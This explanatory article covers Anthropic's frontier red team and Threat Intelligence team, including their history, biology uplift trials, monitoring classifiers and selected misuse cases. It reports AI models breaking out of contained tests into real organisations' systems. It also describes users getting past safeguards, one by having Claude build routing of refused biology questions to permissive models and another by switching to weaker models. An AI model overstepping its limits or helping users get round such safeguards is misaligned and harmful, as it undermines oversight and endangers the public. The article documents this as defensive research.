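# Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Its Reports on the Misuse of Claude

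## What the two teams do and what they publish

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text. They can answer questions, write computer code and, when a user gives them software tools, carry out long tasks by themselves. Criminals, spies and weapons engineers can use the same abilities, and two teams at Anthropic work on that problem. The frontier red team tests what new models could do in areas that matter to national security, such as biological weapons and hacking. The Threat Intelligence team investigates how people have misused Claude.

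The two questions need different evidence. Because testers choose the task, a test can reveal an ability that no criminal has yet used, but it cannot show that anyone would use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes this point about the company's own evaluations in a passage on biology. An investigation deals with real users and sometimes real victims, but only those the company noticed.

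### Testing what a model could do

Red teaming is an old practice in military planning and computer security. An organisation asks people to play the attacker so that it can find its weak points before a real attacker does. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how the company adapted the practice to AI. Specialists with decades of experience in a field such as biosecurity first work with Anthropic's staff to write a threat model. It sets out which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to do harm, and how accurate and how frequent the AI model's answers would need to be. One alarming answer is rarely enough, since doing harm usually takes many correct pieces of information. The specialists then spend a hundred hours or more with the AI model, learning how to get the most out of it, including how to "jailbreak" it, or get around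 its refusals.

Experts can't spend that much time on every new version of Claude, so the team tries to turn what the specialists learned into capability evaluations. These are automated tests of what a model can do, and they can be repeated under controlled conditions. A good test of weapons knowledge is itself sensitive, so the work also requires trusted partners and tight security.

Many of these tests are meant to measure uplift, which is how much more someone can achieve with the AI than without it. A correct answer from Claude is little evidence of uplift if a search engine would have supplied it just as fast. In 2023 Anthropic said it wanted to repeat an experiment comparing the model with a search engine for each generation of models.

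Testers may also work with a less protected system than customers do. In Anthropic's first biology project, they used a private interface without the public service's monitoring and enforcement tools. The results therefore show what the model could do if those tools were absent or failed. The people described in the misuse reports faced the public service's safeguards at the time.

Test results feed into the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules that Anthropic first published in September 2023 and has revised several times. The policy requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3 is the stricter set that the company first applied in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It combines tighter security against theft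 of the model with measures that make it harder for users to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was capable enough to require it, though it had not confirmed this.

The red team has its own blog for research on what frontier models, the most capable of their day, mean for national security. Anthropic lists its subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. The last category is broad, and posts from 2025 include one on Claude running a small shop in the company's office for about a month and another on how much Claude helped staff working with a robot dog.

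The division of labour is not strict. Threat Intelligence belongs to Safeguards, the part of Anthropic that writes and enforces the rules for using Claude, and Safeguards also runs its own tests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists uplift testing with government bodies and private firms before a release among Safeguards' duties. For example, when Anthropic was preparing to let Claude operate a computer, such testing suggested that the feature could help spammers, and the company built new detection methods before launch.

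The red team also draws on Threat Intelligence's work. In June 2026 Anthropic published, on the red team's blog, a study of 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and Threat Intelligence investigations had found the accounts. While the investigators were preparing their September 2026 report, the red team wrote new evaluations to accompany the section on weapons. These tested how well models can locate people from fragments of information and engineer conventional arms.

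### How an investigation runs

Most detection is automatic. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are separate versions of Claude that each scan conversations as they happen for a particular kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Anthropic may also warn the user or close the account.

Some abuse looks harmless when each message is read alone. For example, a few hundred bland political posts may be recognisable as an influence campaign only when read together. To catch such abuse, Anthropic uses software that summarises each interaction and then analyses an account's summaries together, a method it calls hierarchical summarisation. Another tool, Clio, sorts conversations into broad topics so that staff can follow how people use Claude while intruding less on any one user.

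Threat Intelligence looks for what these systems miss. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), the first of the misuse reports, calls the programme a "safety net". Investigators compare an account's activity with normal patterns, check outside threat data against Anthropic's own records, and monitor the forums and messaging channels where offenders gather. They also take tips. One inquiry in the 2026 report began when OpenAI, a rival company, told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own service, and another began with a tip from All Eyes On Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The team traced one group of accounts in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) from public reporting, then found more through private exchanges with other organisations.

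An investigator then has to decide whether a flag or a tip indicates misuse. This is hardest in the sciences, where an honest user and a dangerous one may ask the same question. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a biology grant application. Anthropic still investigated, because the content of the application and the institution behind it were more worrying together than either was alone.

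People who seriously misuse Claude often hold more than one account, so investigators next look for the others by checking for shared network connections, recurring instructions or templates, and signs of common software. In the weapons section of its 2026 report, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as having banned every account it could link to the actor. Any account it failed to link would stay open, and a banned user can try to come back under a new name. One operator in the same report regained access within days.

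Anthropic identifies the actors it writes about by GTG (Generative Threat Group) numbers. A number need not stand for a single person or organisation; one covers three accounts at three different state institutions. Anthropic does not explain how it assigns the numbers, but in the 2026 report all the groups whose number starts with 1 are Chinese, those with 2 Russian and those with 3 Iranian. A second digit of 7 goes with weapons cases. Malpedia, a malware library run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, also indexes Anthropic's reports by GTG number.

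Attribution is the judgement about who is behind an operation. Sometimes users name their employer or city in conversation with Claude. Otherwise investigators rely on account data, the interests that the work appears to serve, and what outsiders have published about the same people. Attribution can come long after discovery. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes activity that the company noticed in mid-September 2025 and understood only after further investigation.

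Anthropic often states its confidence in an attribution as low, medium or high. Intelligence agencies use the same terms to describe how good their evidence is. Each rating applies to a particular claim, not to a whole case. In one 2026 surveillance case, for example, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor and not a government body. In other cases, Anthropic declines to name an organisation.

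The investigators also estimate uplift, which they break down into speed, scale and depth in their cyber reports. The red team can measure uplift by giving the same task to one group with Claude and another without it, but the investigators see only what the actor did with Claude and have to guess how the work would have gone otherwise. The uplift estimates in the misuse reports are therefore informed judgements and should carry less weight than a controlled comparison.

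After banning the accounts, Anthropic decides whom to tell. It has notified victims, government authorities, other AI companies and, in one case, app store operators. It usually says it shares intelligence "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the company. Some of what it shares is indicators of compromise, technical traces such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint that let defenders recognise an attacker. These are most useful when fresh, because an attacker can change an address in minutes.

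Anthropic also uses the findings to improve its safeguards. After the extortion case that opens its August 2025 report, it began building a classifier for that specific kind of activity and another detection method for its routine enforcement. The 2026 study of banned accounts led to updated classifiers and wider use of probes, detectors that use a model's internal activity instead of its words. Some cases expose gaps in Claude's refusals, and Anthropic says it is using those cases in training.

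Anthropic publishes its findings last, sometimes months after banning the accounts involved. Accounts it closed in May 2026 first appeared in its report that September. Its reasons for publishing include helping other developers recognise the same patterns and giving governments a clearer view of new threats. In 2025 Anthropic called its chosen cases representative of broader patterns on its systems, but in 2026 it described that year's cases as not typical, and as the most notable and novel the team had found. Both times, the company picked cases for their interest, so they do not show how common any kind of misuse is.

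### What Anthropic can see

Anthropic often sees misuse early because it can see the work people do on Claude. A social media company usually finds an influence operation when the posts are already circulating, but Anthropic may find it while someone is still choosing targets and drafting the material. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally learned about weapons programmes afterwards, from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas Anthropic can sometimes see engineers working on the software.

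Once the user copies the text or code somewhere else, Anthropic can see little of what happens to it. The company then depends on public reporting, other companies' data and open-source research, which is the study of publicly available material, and it often does not find out what happened. In three of the four cases described in the spring 2025 report, it had not confirmed that the actor ever used the results successfully. Other figures come from the actors' own boasts or from their dashboards, which are poor evidence of real reach if they were built to impress clients.

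Anthropic's monitoring of Claude itself also has gaps. Some customers use Claude under "zero data retention" arrangements, which leave no stored conversations for investigators to read, and in 2026 Anthropic found people using such a channel to conceal their work. Other people divide a job among several companies' models, so each company sees only its own share. A ban stops further work on Claude, but software that Claude has already helped write keeps running.

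### The publications

Most of the material in later sections comes from seven publications. Anthropic names each misuse report after a month, which is not always the month it was released.

- 26 July 2023: *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, a post on the method of expert testing and its first trial, in biology.
- 23 April 2025: the "March 2025" misuse report, with four cases.
- 27 August 2025: the *Threat Intelligence Report*, with ten cases, most of them cybercrime and fraud.
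- 13 November 2025: the espionage report, on a single campaign.
- 23 February 2026: Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese AI companies of illicit distillation, Anthropic's term for covertly collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a rival.
- June 2026: the study of 832 banned accounts, covering bans from March 2025 to March 2026.
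- 10 September 2026: the September 2026 misuse report, on activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven kinds of harm and about forty GTG numbers, plus five biological cases that carry no number.

The date of the September report comes from *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), which covered the report on the news site The Record the following day. That report appears to have been the latest in the series as of early December 2026.

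## How the frontier red team began and where it sits in the company

Logan Graham, who leads the frontier red team, joined Anthropic in November 2022. After a degree in economics and an Oxford doctorate in machine learning, he had spent two years at 10 Downing Street as a special adviser to the British prime minister. According to the CV he submitted to the US Congress in December 2025, he wrote the UK's National AI Strategy there and oversaw its biosecurity strategy. The team he went on to build at Anthropic runs technical tests and spends much of its time explaining the results to governments and the public.

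### Growth since 2022

Graham's CV lists him as leading the team from November 2022, and Goldman's *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (2025), a profile in Fortune, also dates its founding to 2022. Anthropic's statements from 2023 suggest that for some months it was more of a project than a team. In its July 2023 post about the first biology trial, Anthropic said it was still building a research team for this work and invited technical researchers who could prototype quickly to apply.

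Later in 2023, Anthropic described its safety research to the UK government in a submission that included *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. It named six teams working on safety, security and social effects, and said specialists outside those teams were leading some core parts of the work. Anthropic did not name the specialist who ran the national security testing, but described a former UK government official who was "launching a new research team", a description that fits Graham.

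Anthropic had already made a public promise that called for such a team. On 21 July 2023, five days before the post, it joined other companies in commitments announced at the White House, which included internal and external security testing for dangers such as biological and cyber attacks. According to the post, Anthropic was already briefing governments and other AI companies on its biology findings, and was piloting a process for companies to report such risks to one another. It also wanted new, impartial organisations to carry out national security tests, so that companies would not be the only ones testing.

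The team grew slowly even as the company expanded fast. Sam Schechner of The Wall Street Journal reported 11 members in December 2024. Goldman put the number at about 15 in September 2025, and three months later Graham's CV listed 15 researchers plus "dozens of external contractors".

Anthropic has not announced a headcount for the team since then. When it merged the team with two others in March 2026, the three had about 30 people in total, so the team could have grown only modestly by that point. Graham was still in charge that July, when *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) reported on a television interview he had given.

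The team's subjects have shifted somewhat. In early 2025 it had small sub-teams for biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025), a recruiting post by a team member, describes how each sub-team decided what a dangerous model in its field would look like, designed tests for the abilities such a model would need, and tried to predict when those abilities would appear. Other staff built and ran the tests that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires.

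For 2026 the team chose to focus on AI systems that improve themselves and act with little supervision, especially those that can control physical equipment. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* offered work on having Claude run several kinds of robot at once and on building "defensive agents" that could detect or defeat hostile AI systems. The company also sought someone to study slower dangers, which it calls emerging risks. The projects suggested in *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* included looking for businesses that AI already runs by itself and testing how well models without safeguards could help someone control other people.

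Biosecurity has become less prominent in Anthropic's descriptions of the team. The list of subjects on Anthropic's current *Frontier Red Team* page has "national security" where biosecurity used to be. This may only be a change of wording, since biological weapons are a national security matter. But the four posts at the top of that page in late 2026 were all about cryptography or software security, and several described tools for defenders. In one project, the team used Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source software libraries in a few weeks. Anthropic now asks the team to produce evidence of new risks and build early versions of defences against them.

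### Recruits and purpose

In 2025 the team included a bioengineering expert, three physicists, and Keane Lucas, a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. Graham told Goldman that he most wanted "craftiness" in team members, since the work often consists of outwitting a model to find out what it can do. The two 2026 job advertisements require only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and offer between $320,000 and $850,000 a year. Both stress running experiments quickly and being able to explain the results to non-engineers.

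Graham also said that people who choose to join are more "AGI-pilled" than average, by which he meant convinced that AI models will keep getting better. This could bias their work, since researchers who expect rapid progress may be quicker to see it in an ambiguous result. The team says it fixes its tests and thresholds before a model is ready, which reduces that risk, though bias could still affect the choice of thresholds.

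Graham described the frontier red team's job as protecting society from Anthropic's own products, whereas an ordinary security red team protects its employer from outsiders. Its members ask what a malicious person could do with a model now and what models will be able to do a year later.

This makes the findings harder to act on. A company loses nothing by fixing a security flaw in its network, but a dangerous ability in a model is often a reason to buy the model. The ability to find software flaws, for instance, is as useful to a programmer who wants to fix them as to a thief. Anthropic can respond by adding safeguards, restricting who may use the model or delaying its release, but each of these can drive customers away.

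The team cannot do some tests itself. Nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that the US Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude in a classified environment. Anthropic contributed what it had learned from testing for other kinds of weapons. According to Goldman, the tests showed that the models could not give away sensitive nuclear information, and the two sides then developed a tool that flags worrying nuclear conversations.

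### The duty to publish

Anthropic's red team has explicit instructions to publicise the risks it finds, and Goldman reported that similar groups at other AI companies do not. Graham said that, as far as he knew, no other team had the job of finding these risks as fast as possible "and telling the world about them".

Rivals do publish some uncomfortable results. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The difference Graham described is that his team has a mandate to publish routinely.

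The team became much more visible in the summer of 2025. Goldman dated the launch of the team's own site, red.anthropic.com, to August, although its oldest posts are dated June. The site was modeled on the informal research notes that two other Anthropic teams were already publishing. Anthropic said it hoped the posts would be useful to policymakers, civil society and other AI researchers. Also in August, Lucas spoke at DEF CON, a large hackers' convention in Las Vegas, about Claude's results in hacking contests. The team had never presented there before.

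The duty to disclose findings has limits. Anthropic withheld the details of its 2023 biology findings as highly sensitive. This is hard to object to, because a full account of how a model helps with a biological weapon would help someone make one. Graham told Goldman that the team had worked out which information was too sensitive to share and who was responsible for handling it. Goldman did not report those rules, so readers cannot tell whether an omission protects the public or the company.

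Anthropic also wants the team to publish more than measurements, and in the autonomy advertisement it asks for "compelling demonstrations" that will inform policymakers and the public. A demonstration can make a real danger easy to grasp. But the people who build it choose the case that best makes their point, so it is weaker evidence than a test they would have published whatever the result.

### From the policy division to the Anthropic Institute

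When Goldman wrote about the team in 2025, it was part of Anthropic's policy division under Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had earlier led policy work at OpenAI. Other safety and security teams, including Safeguards, reported to the technical leadership. Daily work was probably less divided, since Heaton, writing seven months earlier, described a technical research team "embedded inside both" the policy and the research organisations.

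The arrangement was unusual. Goldman reported that testers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat closer to technical security and research. OpenAI's red teaming feeds into its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities that plays a similar role to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind runs its own safety evaluations.

Clark told Goldman that putting the team under policy was a "very intentional decision". He said the team exists to produce evidence that the company needs for its own choices and the public needs to argue sensibly about AI. For example, Anthropic had repeatedly told the White House that it expected very powerful AI systems by late 2026 or early 2027, and Clark said this forecast came directly from the kinds of tests the team was running. He trusted the scores because the tests had never been published, so no model could have learned the answers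 in training.

The example supports Clark's case, since a policy department that makes forecasts to a government should have measurements to support them. But keeping a test secret to protect it from contamination also stops outsiders from checking whether it measures what Anthropic says it does, so the White House had to take the forecast largely on trust.

Jen Weedon, who studies the red teaming of AI systems and lectures at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, told Goldman that a red team's place in a company shapes its incentives. She argued that by putting the team in its policy division, Anthropic was signalling that catastrophic risks are political, reputational and regulatory problems as well as technical ones. She thought the choice probably gave the company leverage in Washington, and that it showed how talk about safety can also serve as business strategy,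 a charge other critics have made more bluntly.

Weedon's argument is about incentives, and she did not claim that the team had distorted any result. A team whose head deals with governments has some reason to prefer findings that will impress them. Any other position inside the company would also bring pressure. If the team reported to the people who build and release models, for example, it would have a reason to find nothing that might delay a launch.

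Some of what the team has published goes against the incentive to alarm. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025), Anthropic reported rapid progress in hacking and biology but judged that its models still fell short of posing substantially elevated risks to national security. Lucas's DEF CON talk included Claude's failures, such as making up the secret codes it was supposed to capture. These examples make deliberate exaggeration less likely, but they don't rule out the possibility that the team's position influences what it chooses to study.

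On 11 March 2026 Anthropic created the Anthropic Institute, an internal research organisation, to study and report on how powerful AI will affect society. It put Clark in charge, with the new title of Head of Public Benefit. The Institute took in the frontier red team, the Economic Research team, and the Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use AI. Its research agenda covers jobs and the economy, threats and resilience, the behaviour of AI systems in real use, and the use of AI to develop more AI. The red team's work relates most directly to threats and AI development.

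Sarah Heck, previously the head of external affairs, took over Clark's old policy department. In its announcement, Anthropic described Public Policy as working on subjects where the company already has "defined priorities and perspectives", including export controls and energy costs. The Institute's job was to report "candidly" on what the company was learning. The red team is therefore formally separate from the people who argue Anthropic's case to lawmakers. This partly addresses Weedon's concern, although the team kept Clark as its boss, and he had run policy for more than five years.

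The separation may also be looser than the announcement implies. Both job advertisements for 2026 place the team within the Policy organisation, though they are undated and may have been written before the change in March. But Anthropic labelled its study of banned accounts, published in June, both "Policy" and "Frontier Red Team".

### Independence over releases

The team's results can change what Anthropic does with a model. Its assessments informed the decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. In February 2025, worrying results from a biology trial delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days, according to Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, which retells a TIME investigation.

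The red team has influence, but under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force when Opus 4 came out, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement on safeguards. Anthropic does not mention a veto in any of its descriptions of the team, and it does not explain what happens if the team believes a model is too dangerous to release and the executives disagree.

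The team itself has presented its work as a way to speed the company up. In the March 2025 post, Anthropic wrote that the testing "helps us move faster, not slower", because preparing tests and safeguards in advance lets the company release new models with confidence. That is a reasonable aim for a company that intends to keep building such systems, but it also means that the team takes part in the race it is meant to watch.

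The alignment stress-testing team, a separate group at Anthropic, checks the frontier red team's work by reviewing the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and looking for flaws in them. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, by a member of the team, describes it as a "second line of defense" behind the people who run the tests. The team does not run the required tests itself, as it explained in *Introducing alignment stress testing at Anthropic*. Its reviewers are therefore independent of the testers, though both work for Anthropic.

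Government institutes in the United States and Britain also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release under voluntary agreements, and Anthropic used their analysis in deciding which safeguards the model needed. This testing is close to the outside testing that Anthropic called for in 2023, but a company can leave a voluntary agreement.

In February 2026 Anthropic also loosened its rules for responding to test results. The Next Web reported that the new Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company only to matching its competitors' safety efforts, whereas it had previously promised to act alone if necessary. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If The Next Web's description is right, Anthropic is less bound to act on an alarming result from the red team than it was in 2025, because its response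 now depends partly on what other companies are doing.

The team also depends on the company for computing power, which large-scale tests and paying customers both need in large amounts. Clark said in March 2026 that, apart from the resources for the initial training of its most advanced models, Anthropic divides its computing power each week according to what seems most important. It had set aside no fixed share for the Institute. He expected no conflicts, Field reported in The Verge article *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*.

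### Independence over publication

Field also asked Clark what would happen if the Institute's researchers found something that made Anthropic look bad. Clark answered that the founders have similar values about public disclosure, and that he and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had agreed the week before that transparency was important even when it hurt the company's image. He also noted that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may pursue goals other than profit.

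That legal form offers less protection than Clark's answer suggests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows the directors to publish an embarrassing finding but does not clearly require them to, and they could argue that a particular disclosure would do more harm than good.

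So the assurance depends mainly on the founders. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Goldman in 2025 that the test of Anthropic's seriousness was whether it would put its business second when its policy team raised legitimate national security concerns. He noted that the same leaders might not be there when that happened. The share offering would leave the founders with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company would elect most of the board. These arrangements make a sudden change of direction less likely, but neither gives the red team a right to publish.

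Anthropic has published bad news about its own models under the Frontier Red Team label at least once. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, the company admitted that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to be contained. It found the incidents by searching its own records and urged other companies to search theirs.

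It began that search only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident nine days earlier. Three outside organisations had also been affected, so keeping quiet would have been hard to defend. A harder case would be a damaging result that nobody outside the company could discover. Anthropic has not said who would make the final decision on whether to publish such a result.

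## Biological risk, from expert trials to reported cases

Anthropic's testing for national security risks began with biology. In the first half of 2023, leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning Claude about subjects such as how to design and acquire biological weapons. Anthropic published its conclusions that July.

The experts found that Claude could sometimes give accurate, detailed answers at the level of a specialist. This was rare in most of the areas they studied, but not in all. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and Anthropic thought access to software tools could make them more capable still. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up someone's attempt to misuse biology and let them do things they could not do with the internet alone. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and warned that without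 countermeasures the danger could become real within two to three years.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic withheld the details, including which areas worried the experts and how often Claude gave dangerous answers. The company also had no comparison group yet, so its statement that the effects were small rested on expert judgement.

The forecast covered the period between July 2025 and July 2026. By Anthropic's own measurements, it has held up well as a prediction of models' abilities. Because of those measurements, Anthropic applied ASL-3, which is meant for models that could give a novice significant help with such weapons, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The forecast has less support as a prediction of harm, since none of the cases Anthropic has published involves a biological attack. The lack of an attack does not refute it, because it applied only if developers did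 nothing, and Anthropic added safeguards. But safeguards on Claude can't fully explain the lack of an attack, because people whom Claude refuses can turn to more permissive models, as at least one group did in 2026.

### The trial that delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, five members of the red team were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they learned that the results of a controlled trial suggested the next version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours going over the data in a hotel room and still weren't sure whether the model was safe. Their doubts delayed the release by ten days. In November 2026, the company postponed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

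The alarming result probably came from the trials Anthropic described in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a technical document on the model's abilities and risks. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed scoring guide.

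Anthropic ran the trial with two sets of people. Participants from an outside firm, Sepal AI, scored 24% on average with the internet alone and 50% with Claude. Anthropic's own employees scored 27% and 57%. In both sets, the score with Claude was about 2.1 times the score without it. The margins of error were wide, at 9 percentage points without Claude and about 20 with it, so the true effect could have been much smaller or larger.

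Before the trial, Anthropic had decided that an average score of 80% would indicate a need for ASL-3. It had also estimated that a fivefold uplift in a realistic trial would mean significant additional risk, while an uplift of up to 2.8 times would be acceptable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed under all these limits. One Anthropic participant scored 91% with Claude's help, and an attack might need only one such person, whom an average can hide. But even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

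The other biology tests gave mixed results. On 33 difficult questions about biological weapons, Claude beat the experts on 17, short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. It scored 69.7% on a long series of virology tasks, where Anthropic could neither rule out nor confirm a need for ASL-3 if the score fell between 50% and 80%. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and found critical errors that would have prevented success. Anthropic concluded that its existing safeguards were adequate, but saw a "substantial probability" that the next model would need ASL-3.

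A month later, Anthropic presented these findings to a wider audience in its March 2025 progress post. It reported that within a year Claude had gone from trailing world-class virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to comfortably beating them. Claude was still worse than human experts at interpreting scientific figures, and the company judged that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps towards a weapon.

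### Why Opus 4 received stricter safeguards

For the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, Anthropic repeated the planning trial with participants from Sepal AI and another contractor, Mercor. Each group had eight to ten people and up to two days. According to the Claude 4 system card, people with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those with Claude Sonnet 4, the less capable of the two new models, scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, with margins of 11 to 13 points on these scores. The uplift was 1.7 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

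The figure for Opus 4 was still below 2.8, the top of the range that Anthropic considered acceptable. But the company thought it was too close to that limit to rule out ASL-3, and some other tests supported caution. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks, where the mark that counted in favour of ASL-3 was 0.80. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process. More reassuringly, every participant in the planning trial made critical mistakes.

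These numbers depend heavily on how people grade the plans. Under Deloitte's updated scoring guide, the uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 times to 1.53, a drop of more than a quarter. By comparison, a rise of only 11% would have put Opus 4 over the limit.

The trial also could not have measured more than a fourfold uplift, because the internet-only group scored 25% and the Claude group could score at most 100%. Anthropic associated significant additional risk with a fivefold uplift, so the trial could help show that a model was safe enough, but not that it had reached the higher level of danger.

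Anthropic called the decision a precaution, which fits this evidence, and kept Sonnet 4 under the older safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had also started work on ASL-3 before any model needed it. That made the precaution easier to take. In an interview with Perrigo for *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan said that Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons, and spoke of someone trying to synthesise a virus like the one that causes COVID.

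Outsiders had little to compare these results with. In a July 2025 survey of seven AI companies, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

Anthropic does not run its own tests for nuclear weapons. Its formal partner since February 2024 has been the National Nuclear Security Administration, which helped develop the nuclear classifier. The agency gives Anthropic only general scores and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results. Anthropic therefore has to rely on the government's judgement of what is dangerous, and the public has to rely on both the government and the company.

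### Whether the tests measure real danger

Writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and persistence. Anthropic accepts that its written trials are much weaker evidence than a realistic trial would be, and that it does not know how much of the uplift in a test would carry over to the real world.

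The red team answered sceptics in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Some of the evidence against Anthropic's concern came from an outside experiment in 2023, similar in design to the company's planning trials. It found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with a language model and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic replied that models had improved substantially since then. That is plausible given the Opus 4 results, but it does not address the difference between writing a plan and carrying it out in a laboratory.

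Anthropic had tried to study that gap in 2024, when it had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude's help and others with only the internet. It saw no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many experts believe. Both conclusions are weak because the group was tiny and the procedures were simple, which may have left little room for Claude to help.

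Larger trials are needed, and in September 2025 Anthropic was co-sponsoring one through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the pandemic prevention charity Sentinel Bio. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised laboratory trial comparing novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. It had 153 participants and was published in 2026. Few people in either group completed the full sequence of tasks, and the AI group was no more likely to do so. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. The trial is the strongest evidence so far that high scores on written tests overstate the help a novice would get in a laboratory. However, it tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

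Automated tests have a different weakness, which is that they can't distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one once both score near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* examined whether Anthropic's evidence supported the ASL-3 decision. In early 2023, AI models mostly scored below human experts on published multiple-choice biology tests. Epoch AI found that models have since clearly passed the experts and approached perfect scores on most of these tests. Anthropic had concluded that one public set of laboratory questions had this weakness, and stopped using it to rule out ASL-3.

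The red team argued for caution because it considered AI-assisted biological attacks unlikely but very severe in their consequences, since a virus can spread far beyond its first target. It added that cheaper and more standardised laboratory supplies have removed some of the practical obstacles that used to protect the public. It acknowledged that people within Anthropic disagree about the size of the risk and about whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

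Written trials have continued to show a large effect. Claude Mythos Preview is a 2026 model that Anthropic did not release to the general public. *Section 2*, a set of notes on its system card, reports a virology trial in which the control group scored 27% on average and the best group with Mythos Preview scored 68%. People using Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The scores are close to those for Opus 4 a year before, but the tasks differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether progress has slowed.

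### The five cases of 2026

The trials concentrated on novices, while the biology section of the September 2026 misuse report describes professional scientists doing dual-use research, which could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of their institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

The first case began with the grant application that a classifier blocked in May 2026. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and better escape the immune system. Such work might lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where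 the company does not offer it.

Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the networks behind them, and told governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator was back within days. The developer then changed the service so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models instead. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developer had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude edited the write-ups.

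In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that the two models gave limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The project was at an early stage, but the researcher's group probably had physical access to virus samples, which a novice would not have.

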